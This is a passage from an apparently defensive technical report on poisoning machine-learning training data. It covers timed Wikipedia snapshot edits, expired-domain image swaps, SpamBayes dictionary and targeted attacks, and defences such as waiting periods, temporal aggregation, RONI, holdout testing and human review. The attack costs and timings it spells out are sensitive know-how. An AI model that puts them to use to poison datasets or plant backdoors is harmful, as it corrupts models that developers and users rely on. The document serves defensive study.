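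If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached a page at 14:10, the next one would reach it about 14 hours and 10 minutes after starting. Wikimedia didn't publish a copying time for each page, but the researchers worked it out from which edits the snapshot included. Most of their predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

They then examined 18 months of edits to see how long bad ones lasted. About 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour. An attacker therefore has to edit early enough to get into the snapshot, but late enough that no editor reverts the change first.

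The researchers could narrow each page's copying time only to an interval, so they scored edits conservatively. If Wikimedia copied a page some time between 14:00 and 14:40, an edit made at 13:50 counted as a success only if it survived until 14:40, and an edit made at 14:10 counted as a failure even though it might have been in time. With the best timing, 6.5% of edits counted as successes.

The 6.5% figure is more useful as a rough chance of success for a single edit than as the share of English Wikipedia one attacker could corrupt, since rate limits and bans would probably stop anyone who tried to edit every page. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in one snapshot would need about 3,850 well-timed edits (250 ÷ 0.065). Persistent attackers could do better by restoring an edit after someone reverts it, which the estimate leaves out. It also leaves out false statements that nobody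 noticed, because the researchers made no edits of their own and relied on past reverts.

Of the 35 other language editions examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, mainly because Wikimedia copies smaller editions faster and at more predictable times.

### Making edits wait

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. In the first, Wikimedia would copy pages in random order over a longer period. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if copying took 24 hours, a bad edit would be in place for only about a tenth of that time. This would protect roughly 90% of pages (1 − 2.5 ÷ 24), provided the attacker doesn't use sybil accounts to put the edit back.

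In the second, Wikimedia would freeze a copy of each page, hold it for a set time, and apply any corrections trusted moderators made during that time. It would ignore other people's changes, because an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. On English Wikipedia, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism editors catch from 50% to 90%, so the snapshot would contain a fifth as much vandalism.

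Newer figures suggest that some edits take much longer to undo. A Wikimedia engineer with the username xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 467 million reverted edits across all of the foundation's sites:

| Time since the edit | Reverts already made | Reverts still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 55% | 45% |
| 7 days | 62% | 38% |
| 30 days | 70% | 30% |
| 90 days | 77% | 23% |
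| 1 year | 87% | 13% |

The two sets of figures measure different things. Carlini and colleagues searched for phrases that editors use when they undo an edit, and assumed that the edit just before was the bad one. This method understates how long vandalism lasts. The engineer counted every edit that disappeared when a page returned to an earlier version, including good edits and mass clean-ups on small dictionary sites. A comment on Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, reported that these records also wrongly count some page moves as reverts. The true curve for vandalism probably lies in between.

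Both sets show that the first days of waiting help most. In the engineer's figures, extending the wait from two days to 30 would catch another 15% of the reverts, and waiting 60 days beyond that would catch only another 7%.

### What Wikimedia and dataset builders changed

Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia changed the snapshot system in January 2026, apparently for other reasons. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), engineers describe releasing a new export system and ending the mid-month snapshots. They call the new files more stable and don't mention poisoning, random order or a waiting period.

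The new files draw on a table of current pages that Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, so the old method of predicting when each page is copied may no longer work for them. However, an attacker might now need to know only when the last daily update before the export runs. The engineers also had no plan to retire the old system's file of current articles, which may be as predictable as before.

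The foundation added SHA-256 checksums to the new files, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Users can check that their download is intact, but a snapshot that contains a bad edit still has a valid checksum.

Many image datasets are lists of web links, so someone who buys an expired domain can poison a dataset by replacing images after its builder has checked them. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset that Carlini and colleagues examined. After they reported this, the maintainers of six datasets published checksums of the original images so that altered ones could be rejected. Checksums also reject many harmless images. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were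 still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them.

Operators who quarantine data face the same problem if they store a link to a user's file instead of the file itself. The user could submit a harmless file, wait for it to pass the gates, and then replace it.

### Holding edits until someone approves them

Some Wikipedia editions hold back edits from untrusted users. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 editions that do this with a system called FlaggedRevs in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*. Edits from trusted users appear at once, while readers see edits from newcomers and people without accounts only after a trusted volunteer approves them. The German edition automatically trusts users after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments.

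The researchers compared the year before each edition adopted the system with the year after. Because the editions vary widely in size, they expressed each change in standard deviations of that edition's monthly figures. The number of bad edits that became visible fell by 1.8 standard deviations for edits by people without accounts and by 1.3 overall. A large fall was almost guaranteed, since the system hides edits until someone approves them. The researchers counted an edit as bad only if somebody reverted it, so the result doesn't show how many subtle falsehoods the reviewers let through.

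The side effects were small. People without accounts made somewhat fewer edits, but newly registered users did not. Volunteers rejected about the same share of edits as before, so review did not teach people to contribute better. About 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits never appeared had come back to edit again, and the system reduced that rate by 2%. The study could reliably detect only fairly large changes in monthly activity (about 0.4 standard deviations or more), so it may have missed smaller side effects.

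The bigger drawback was how much of reviewers' time the system took. The German edition had almost 20,000 people with review rights, and the median wait for edits by people without an account was two hours. The Russian edition had about 2,400 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. In 2017 Wikimedia stopped adding the system to new editions because of technical problems and the staff it required.

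These editions publish their review records, so a dataset builder could train on the last approved version of each page instead of the newest one. Product operators could similarly hold newcomers' data for review, probably with less effect on contributors, because someone who taps a thumbs up never sees whether that rating reached the training set. But a product rarely has thousands of volunteers to review the held data.

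### Why ratings need more than a wait

Like product feedback, Wikipedia edits come from strangers, often through accounts that cost almost nothing, and developers collect them in batches. But edits are public, so anyone who knows the subject can see a false statement and remove it, whereas only the user and the operator can see a vote on a chatbot's answer. A revert also replaces the bad text, while a later honest vote leaves the dishonest one in the dataset. Storing votes for 30 days without reviewing them therefore removes none of the dishonest ones.

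Delay therefore helps only if something can expose bad data during the wait. The operator may ban the account that submitted it, a customer may report a fraudulent payment, or a technician may find that a sensor was broken. If an attacker submits 1,000 poisoned votes and the operator exposes 90% of them in time, 100 remain, which was about enough for the attack to work in one of the MIT experiments.

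The Wikipedia attack also suggests using a minimum age instead of a fixed cut-off date. Suppose an operator retrains on the 1st of each month with all the votes collected so far, and its fraud team usually takes ten days to ban a fake account. Votes that an attacker casts on the 28th will enter the training data before the account is banned. If the operator instead admits only votes that are at least 14 days old, and drops those from accounts banned in the meantime, voting late no longer helps the attacker.

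To choose the length of the wait, the operator can measure how long past cases of abuse took to discover. This record omits cases that nobody discovered, so it makes any wait look more effective than it is. A longer wait also has the drawback of training the model on older traffic.

### Labels that change during the wait

Sometimes an example stays the same but its label becomes more accurate, as is well documented for antivirus verdicts. VirusTotal, an online service, runs a file through dozens of antivirus scanners, and developers of malware detectors often use the results as training labels. The scanners may miss a new malicious file until their makers have studied it. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022), which used 25 million VirusTotal reports, notes that verdicts on files first seen shortly before a scan have probably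 not settled.

*Maat* (2020), which describes a tool for labelling Android apps, reports that only 15% of the apps in one dataset kept exactly the same set of scanner verdicts between 12 and 26 April 2019. An app counted as changed if even one scanner's verdict changed, so the other 85% did not necessarily switch between "malicious" and "harmless".

The changes do not always make labels more accurate. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) describes an app whose number of warnings stayed the same because two scanners changed their verdicts in opposite directions. VirusTotal also removed scanners that had correctly identified two other apps as malicious. An operator should therefore fetch the label again after the wait but keep the earlier one with its date, so an analyst can examine files whose verdicts keep changing.

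### A guarantee based on time

Many defences against poisoning work only up to some number of poisoned examples, and an attacker with enough accounts can exceed it. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead put a limit on when the attacker is active. They assume that the attacker can add or remove any amount of data during that time but cannot backdate it. They describe an attack by two measures, here counted in months:

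earliness = last month of data collection − first poisoned month + 1

duration = last poisoned month − first poisoned month + 1

If collection ends in December and an attacker was active in September and October, the attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of two.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model on each month's data and lets the most recent models vote. Suppose a spam filter uses 12 monthly models. For one message, 11 models vote "spam", and only the oldest votes "not spam". An attacker who was active in the last few months could have changed only the models from those months. In the worst case, all of their votes switch:

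| Months the attack covers | "Spam" votes left | "Not spam" votes at most | Is "spam" guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Last 3 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Last 4 | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| Last 5 | 6 | 6 | No |
| Last 6 | 5 | 7 | No |

The filter's answer is therefore safe from any attack that began within the last four months, however many poisoned emails the attacker sent. New data still enters training immediately, but each month controls only one vote in 12, much as a contribution cap limits each account.

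An operator with little data may want to train each model on several months. One poisoned month then affects several models:

models affected ≤ duration + months of data per model − 1

With three months of data per model, a two-month attack can change four votes instead of two.

Wang and Feizi tested the method by having models sort 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017 into 41 categories. They simulated monthly updates and tested each month's headlines on models trained only on earlier months. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, and voting among 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. Voting also guaranteed correct answers for what they call a sizeable share of headlines, even against attacks that started 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted 6 to 9 months. The guarantee covers only correct answers, so at this level of accuracy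 many headlines had no protection.

In the headline data, older examples also help some topics and harm others. When the researchers trained a single model on the latest 12 months of data instead of the latest month, accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, while accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, which hid both changes.

The method requires little extra training, because the operator trains one new model each month and reuses the old ones. In the experiment, all the monthly models shared a fixed language model that turned headlines into numbers. An operator who retrained that language model on operational data would lose the guarantee, since one poisoned month could then influence every vote. Voting also works poorly for chatbots, because their free-form answers rarely match word for word. An operator could use it for a spam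 filter or perhaps a reward model, but Wang and Feizi tested it only on headlines.

### What a patient attacker can do

The guarantee fails when the attack lasts long enough. In the spam example, an attacker who poisons six of the 12 monthly models can change the answer. If each model trains on three months of data, the attacker needs to be active in only two months, three months apart, because each month of poisoned data affects three models.

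A longer attack needn't cost much more. If it takes 100 poisoned examples to corrupt a monthly model and each account may contribute five a month, the same 20 accounts can supply enough every month. They mainly have to avoid detection for longer. If the operator bans 20% of them each month, only about 26% will remain after six months. But the attacker can replace banned accounts for as little as 10 cents each, so the operator also has to link the new accounts to the same campaign.

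Wang and Feizi suggest that forcing attacks to last longer gives other defences more data. Their calculation could also help investigators decide how far back to look. If a filter's answer is safe from any attack that began within the last four months, an attack that produced that answer must have started earlier.

Attackers may also try to get around the timestamps by editing an old post on a forum or help site and leaving its original date in place. The operator should treat an edited record as new and restart its waiting period.

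A waiting period cannot stop a poisoned example that nobody recognises as bad. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could make gradual changes to Wikipedia that look valid to human reviewers but alter what a model learns. Such edits could stay in place for years and pass any test based on age.

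## Replaying a holdout: the SpamBayes email filter

Data that looks harmless to every reviewer may still change how a model behaves. Holdout replay tests for that change directly by comparing a trial model's answers on the trusted holdout with those of a model trained without the new data. An early version of this gate appears in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), in which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time, and then tried to detect their own attack emails.

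The attack scenario assumes an organisation that retrains the filter about once a week on all its users' mail. The attacker can only send emails, which the organisation correctly labels as spam for training, so a check for false labels like those in the BlenderBot 3 study would find nothing wrong.

### How SpamBayes scores words

SpamBayes gives each word a score based on where it has appeared:

word score = s ÷ (s + h)

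Here s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of normal emails that do. A word found only in normal mail scores 0, and one found only in spam scores 1. The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, because a few emails are weak evidence. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a score for the whole email. By default, an email scoring up to 0.15 counts as normal, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is marked "unsure".

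Suppose the organisation has trained the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 normal emails, and the word "tender" appears in 50 of the normal ones and no spam. An attacker then sends 100 spam emails containing it. The share s becomes 100 ÷ 5,100, or 0.0196, while h stays at 0.01, so the word's score rises from 0 to 0.66. A company name found in only five normal emails would rise from 0 to 0.95, before the adjustment for rare words.

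### Two attacks

The first attack was indiscriminate. Each attack email contained a whole dictionary, so that the filter would associate ordinary words with spam. The researchers added 101 emails, each with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, to a training set of 10,000. The filter then misclassified 36% of normal mail, which would make most people switch it off. The attack emails were so long that about 200 of them contained over six times as many words as the whole original training set. A length limit would stop this crude version, but an attacker could spread the dictionary over more emails.

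The second attack was targeted. To hide a competitor's bid, the attacker sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of products and staff. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails, with a filter trained on 5,000 messages. When 300 attack emails included 30% of the target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. They describe 300 emails as 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. With 100 attack emails and half of the target's words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

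### Reject on Negative Impact

The defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests one candidate email at a time:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many of the 50 validation emails each filter classifies correctly.
4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the difference.
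5. Reject the candidate if the average loss exceeds a threshold t.

As a formula:

impact = average of (number correct with the candidate − number correct without it)

reject if impact < −t

This only works with a small training set, because one email among 21 can visibly change the filter, while one among 10,000 would usually change almost nothing.

Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified normal emails by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by 4.4, so any threshold between those values caught all the dictionary emails without a false rejection. But no false rejections among 120 emails is compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 2.5%. In a larger follow-up, the Berkeley team again caught every dictionary email but wrongly rejected about 3% of non-attack emails. As a result, the filter's accuracy on normal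 mail fell by two or three percentage points, although it recognised more spam.

RONI couldn't distinguish the targeted attack emails from ordinary spam. Each attack email makes the filter less accurate on one future message, and the 50 validation emails contain few of that message's distinctive words. In the follow-up, most of the attacks succeeded despite RONI, which removed only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target message's words and 25% when the attacker knew them all.

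RONI also did poorly in later tests. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues tried it against targeted attacks on several security classifiers in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). It undid none of the attacks in the cases where it finished running. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested RONI on models that predict a number and found that it increased their error by 18% compared with using no defence, though that version drew its validation examples from data that could itself contain poison.

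### Why five changed answers are invisible

A bigger holdout seems the obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. If a model answers a share p of n independent cases correctly, chance in the choice of cases gives its measured accuracy a standard error of:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 10,000 cases at 95% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. An attack that changes five answers from right to wrong lowers accuracy by 0.05 points, about a quarter of the standard error. The holdout would need about 760,000 cases for a drop of 0.05 points to equal two standard errors.

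The developer can reduce the noise by running both models on the same cases and counting only the answers that differ. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the net loss is b − c, with a standard error of about √(b + c) cases. Suppose harmless retraining flips 100 answers, 50 in each direction. The standard error is then 10 cases, so a net loss of five is still within the noise.

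With language models, some of the noise comes from randomness in the answers. The developer can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In an example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this reduced the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 percentage points to 1 or 2.

These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. If a developer writes 2,000 questions and paraphrases each one five ways, the 10,000 cases may provide little more information than the original 2,000, and the standard error rises towards 0.5 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports that accounting for repeated sampling can make standard errors more than three times as large as the usual ones.

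One check is to measure how much the score moves when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. For holdout replay, the developer can train two trial models on the same clean data with different random seeds. If their scores differ by 0.3 points, a 0.3-point drop after adding new data is no evidence of poisoning.

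### Splitting the holdout by topic

A targeted attack concentrates its damage, so the same five changed answers are easier to see among fewer cases. The table assumes that all five are about one topic and that accuracy on that topic was 95% before the attack.

| Cases on the topic | Accuracy after the attack | Standard error | Drop, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 94.95% | 0.2 points | 0.2 |
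| 1,000 | 94.5% | 0.7 points | 0.7 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.2 points | 2.3 |
| 20 | 70% | 4.9 points | 5.1 |

An operator could therefore split 10,000 cases into 100 topics of 100 cases each. But even if the model's true accuracy were still 95% on every topic, about three of the 100 would score 90% or lower by chance. A low score on one topic is therefore a reason to retest that topic with fresh cases, and only a second low score would justify holding the release.

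Splitting helps only if the holdout contains cases the attack affects. The competitor's future bid would not be in any sample of old mail, however carefully the operator sorted it. Similarly, the MIT team's upvote attack barely changed scores on a general knowledge test.

### Testing what an attacker would want

The operator can instead list the behaviors an attacker would gain from changing and write tests for each one. For a shopping assistant, the tests might cover refund instructions and recommendations between rival brands. A coding assistant needs tests for whether the code it writes still verifies a website's identity.

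Such tests can be much smaller because a healthy model should almost never give the attacker's answer. If the poisoned model gives it with probability q on each question, then:

chance that m questions all miss the attack = (1 − q)^m

To have a 95% chance of seeing the bad answer at least once, the operator needs to ask roughly 3 ÷ q questions, where q is the fraction of the time the attack works. That is 60 questions if the attack works 5% of the time and 300 if it works 1% of the time.

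It is hard to know what to test. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for excessive flattery before its April 2025 update. Backdoors are even harder to test for, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

Testing examples one by one may not be enough, even if the operator knows the attacker's target. Suciu and colleagues also built a version of RONI that measures each example's effect on the case the attacker targeted. It undid only 15% to 40% of the attacks, because many poisoned examples had little effect individually. In the test where it undid 40%, the model's overall performance fell to about two thirds of its original level. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that this version assumes knowledge a defender may not have.

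### One example, one batch or one source

Testing examples separately also takes a lot of computation. Five trials for each of 10,000 emails require about 50,000 trainings, which is feasible for SpamBayes because its training consists mostly of counting words. Suciu and colleagues could not run RONI on an image classifier, where it would have needed more than 50,000 trainings for each threshold they wanted to try.

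Testing a whole batch requires only one trial model and a baseline, and it can reveal damage that examples cause in combination. But if the test fails, the operator has to reject the whole batch or search for the cause. An attacker could exploit this by spoiling every batch, so that the model never receives an update.

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses provenance, the record of where data came from. They group examples by source, such as a sensor, an account or a firmware version. For each source, they train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except that source's data. If the second model does better on a trusted set, they remove that source's data. If 12 devices supply 1,000 examples, this takes about a dozen comparisons instead of 1,000.

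The test used artificial data with two classes, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The compromised devices sent only poisoned data, and the attack was indiscriminate.

| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Grouped by source | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 66% | 89% |
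| 50 | 10% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 93% |
| 50 | 20% | 62% | 66% | 73% | 93% |
| 50 | 30% | 50% | 51% | 73% | 93% |

Grouping was much better than RONI in most of these tests, but in the fourth row it was worse than having no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues attribute such results to false rejections, which do more harm when each device supplies more data. Their rule probably contributes, because it removes a source if doing so brings any improvement, even of one case. An honest source can easily fail that test by chance.

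A threshold would protect honest sources, but the operator has to tune it. *Dancing in the Dark* (2018), which describes training among parties that don't trust each other, tried thresholds from 0.5% to 5%. Lower thresholds removed attackers sooner but increased false rejections, especially when the system also added noise for privacy. The size of the trusted set also matters. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) applied the idea behind RONI to model updates from separate devices, using only 100 validation examples, so a single changed answer moves accuracy by one percentage point.

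Several sources working together can defeat the comparison. If two accounts are used to train the model on the same false data, removing either one leaves the other, so neither appears responsible. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed independent sources and left collusion for later work. An operator could group accounts by something harder to vary, such as a payment card or device.

Another option is to start from trusted data and add one source at a time. Baracaldo and colleagues suggested this for cases where most of the data is poisoned, but did not test it. It would expose either of the two colluding accounts if that account's data were harmful on its own. The full mixture would still need a final test, given the findings of Clarke and colleagues.

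### Estimating the effect without retraining

Newer methods try to avoid most of the training. An influence function, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, estimates how a model's output would change if the developer added or removed one training example. The usual formula is:

influence = −g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train

Each g is a gradient, which describes how a small change to the model's parameters would affect its error on one example. H describes how those gradients change. If the two gradients point the same way, training on one example should reduce the error on the other, and the influence is negative.

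In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) applied such estimates to models that summarise documents. They trained once on the suspect data, then estimated each example's influence on 1,000 clean documents. The 20% of examples with the largest influence, in either direction, included 87% to 89% of the poisoned ones. The calculation took under an hour on one graphics processor for models with 400 million parameters.

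That ranking only narrows the search. If 500 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, the top fifth would contain about 440 of them and 1,560 legitimate examples, and would miss about 60 poisoned ones. Thota and Nilizadeh then checked the highly ranked examples for signs such as a summary whose tone contradicts its document. They poisoned 2.5% to 50% of the data in their tests, far more than an attacker could usually get into a large service. Like RONI, the estimate depends on the clean documents, so it may miss an attack on a subject they don't cover.

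Their second method needs no training data. It makes small changes to the opening sentences of a document and checks whether the model then leaves those sentences out of its summary. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to such changes as clean ones, and the test distinguished the two perfectly under standard attacks. It caught 95% to 98% of poisoned models when the attackers knew about the defence. The operator can use the test without guessing the attacker's target, but the sign it looks for is specific to summaries.

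Developers can also save money by using a smaller trial model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing training data, using a model with 125 million parameters to predict results for one with 1 billion. Minor changes to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, could reverse the small model's ranking of two datasets. With a very low rate, the correlation between the two models' rankings was above 0.95.

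This supports using small trials to judge the general quality of data, which is what they measured. It doesn't show that such trials detect targeted poisoning, and a model that learns very slowly might never pick up the planted behaviour. The 250-document result of Souly and colleagues held across model sizes, which gives some reason to hope that a small model would pick it up. An operator that plants harmless test examples to find its own poisoning threshold can also check whether the small model learns from them.

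### Keeping the holdout closed and current

If contributors can add to the holdout, they can influence the test of their own data. Baracaldo and colleagues showed this in a small simulation. A compromised source had shifted the boundary between two classes from its true position at 0 to 2.84. Removing the source's data from training moved the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation set still contained the source's false labels. When the researchers removed those labels too, the repaired model scored 93%, and the test correctly identified the source.

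This suggests that operators with no trusted data can fall back on excluding each source's data from its own evaluation. But other accounts controlled by the same attacker could still skew the evaluation in its favour. Data from a controlled source is safer, though Koh and colleagues warn that it may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that defences built on it fail if an attacker corrupts that data.

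The holdout's contents should stay secret as well, so that attackers can't test their poison against it before submitting it. Developers can also weaken the test by repeating it until they get the result they want. If a bad batch has a 10% chance of passing, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of passing at least once.

A closed holdout gradually goes out of date as products change and spammers invent new tricks. If 2% of the stored answers are now wrong, a model that has correctly learned the current answers could score 2 percentage points lower on the holdout, 40 times the drop from the five-case attack. Similarly, RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they resemble normal mail in the old validation set.

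Refreshing the holdout from live traffic keeps it relevant but lets users influence which questions it contains. The operator can limit this by sampling only a few cases per account and having its own staff write the answers. Keeping some cases unchanged alongside the new ones lets the operator compare models over time. For each release, the operator should test the old and new models on the same version of the holdout.

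The operator can also look for changes that the holdout misses by comparing the old and new classifiers, as Bursztein recommends. One way is a "dark launch", in which both run on the same live traffic. This needs no stored answers and always uses current cases. If the classifiers suddenly disagreed about a group of one company's emails, investigators could examine those emails, although the comparison alone wouldn't show which classifier was right.

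## Human review: malware analysts and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

When two classifiers disagree about an email, a person may have to read it and decide which one was right. Human review is slow and expensive, so an operator has to choose what people review, and whether to follow their judgement or the measurements when the two conflict.

The best figures on choosing what to review come from malware detection. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector retrained each week on files submitted to VirusTotal. The study is old, uses a simple linear model, and involves no deliberate poisoning of the training data. But antivirus scanners often miss new malware, and a malicious file labeled harmless in the training data misleads the detector whether or not the mislabeling was deliberate.

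### Which files go to an analyst

Each week the system labelled its training files in this order:

1. If the antivirus scanners agree that a file is malicious, it enters training as malicious.
2. The current detector scores the remaining files. Any file above a high threshold also enters as malicious.
3. Of the files still left, those with the highest scores go to expert analysts until the review budget runs out.
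4. Everything else enters as harmless.

The threshold was 1.25, and a score of 0 separated malicious files from harmless ones. Suppose the scanners have missed five files with scores of 1.6, 1.1, 0.9, 0.1 and −2.0, and the analysts have time for two. The file scoring 1.6 enters training as malicious, the analysts examine the files scoring 1.1 and 0.9, and the other two enter as harmless.

A common alternative, uncertainty sampling, picks the files closest to the border, here 0.1 and 0.9. Miller and colleagues preferred the suspicious files because unreviewed files are labeled harmless by default, so a review corrects a label only when it finds malware. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their full method detected 17 percentage points more malware than uncertainty sampling with the same number of reviews.

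A few dozen expert labels a day would have little effect among thousands of labels from scanners. The researchers therefore gave ten times the normal weight to any file that an analyst had declared harmless. The detector had rated these files as suspicious, and a single example at normal weight would barely have lowered their scores.

### What 80 reviews a day achieved

The data consisted of 1.1 million files from January 2012 to June 2014. The researchers trained the initial model on the first year of files, then tested each weekly model on the files that arrived the following week. They compared detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, or five wrongly flagged files per 1,000 harmless ones.

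| Reviews per day | Analysts' accuracy | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72% |
| 10 | Always right | 77% |
| 80 | Always right | 89% |
| 80 | Recognise 90% of malware, wrongly flag 5% of harmless files | 82% |

With 80 accurate reviews a day, the detector caught 89% of malicious files, compared with 72% without reviews. The first ten daily reviews added about half a percentage point each, and the next 70 added less than a fifth of a point each. More than about 80 reviews a day could have added little, since even a detector trained with mature labels for every file, which no operator could have had at the time, caught only 91%.

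Miller and colleagues describe the system as robust to analysts' mistakes. That is fair in that 82% is still well above the 72% achieved without review, but modest error rates removed 7 of the 17 points that review had gained. The tenfold weight may be part of the reason. If an analyst labels a malicious file harmless, the next detector learns the mistake ten times as strongly as it would have without review. In a system like this, an attacker who expects to fool the analysts would prefer to have the file reviewed.

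Miller and colleagues simulated the analysts by revealing the results of scans made at least eight months after a file first appeared. They counted a file as malicious if at least four of 32 scanners flagged it. The simulated analysts' labels therefore included what the antivirus industry found out months later. Fatigue didn't affect them either, so they were as accurate for the eightieth file of the day as for the first. The researchers left the comparison with real reviewers to future work.

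The budget of 80 also depends on the size of the dataset. The analysts examined roughly 7% of the files, which averaged about 1,200 a day. At McAfee, which was receiving more than 300,000 files a day, 7% would be about 20,000. The researchers suggest training on a random subset instead, since 1.1 million files were enough to beat the commercial scanners. This would also reduce the number of poisoned examples used in training. A random tenth of a batch containing 250 poisoned examples would include about 25 of them, though an attacker with cheap accounts could send ten times as many.

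Waiting for the scanners to improve helped less than human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector without analysts caught 76% of malware. It caught 80% when the researchers corrected each file's label four weeks after the file appeared, and 84% when they did so after one week. Real scanners would do worse, because some malware goes unnoticed for much longer than a month.

### What a random check can find

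Analysts who look only at suspicious files never see the one that scored −2.0. An attacker who can make a file look harmless to the current detector therefore avoids review altogether. Random checks cover that gap, but they need a lot of labour. If a share p of a large batch is poisoned and reviewers check n examples at random, then:

chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.1% and n at 500, this is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The last column below uses 250 poisoned examples in a batch of 1 million.

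| Examples checked | Chance if 0.1% is poisoned | Chance if 0.025% is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2% |
| 500 | 39% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 53% |

Checking 3,000 examples at two minutes each takes 100 hours. If the attacker keeps poisoning the data, an operator who checks 100 random examples in each of 12 retraining cycles has a 70% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, but may already have released several poisoned models by then.

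The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every poisoned example they see. If they recognise only a share r, then p × r replaces p. With r at 10%, the chance of catching at least one poisoned example in 500 checks falls from 39% to 5%. If reviewers cannot see the harm in any of the poisoned examples, the chance is zero.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose the reviewers wrongly flag 5% of honest examples, as the fallible analysts did in the malware study. In 500 checks they will flag about 25 honest examples, while the sample will contain an average of 0.5 poisoned ones. A single flag is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, and the operator needs to check each flagged example again before holding a batch.

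### Aiming the sample

Suppose a batch of 1 million examples contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and an anomaly filter flags the 20,000 most suspicious. Reviewers check a random 500 of the flagged examples. Their chance of finding a poisoned example depends on how many of the 1,000 the filter flagged.

| Poisoned examples among the 20,000 | Share of flagged examples | Chance that 500 checks include one |
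|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 92% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 10% |

In the first row, about 120 checks give a 95% chance, compared with 3,000 random ones. In the third row, targeting gains nothing because the filter does no better than chance. In the last row, targeting is worse than random checking. This can happen in practice, since the language-model judge that Draganov and colleagues tested flagged a smaller share of their subtly poisoned data than of clean data. An operator should therefore keep part of the review budget for random checks, which also show whether the filter is directing reviewers toward poisoned data or away from it.

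Reviewers can cover more data by checking groups of related examples instead of single ones. If 100 votes all promote the same answer to the same question, one reviewer who investigates that answer has in effect checked all 100. Grouping also helps after a reviewer finds a poisoned example. Removing one poisoned example out of 1,000 leaves 999, so the one found is mainly useful for tracing similar examples and the accounts that sent them.

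### How far reviewers can be trusted

There are few published measurements of reviewers' accuracy on operational data. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a related comparison. OpenAI used a language model with web access to find factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, and asked people to judge the same claims independently. The people and the model agreed 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the model tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

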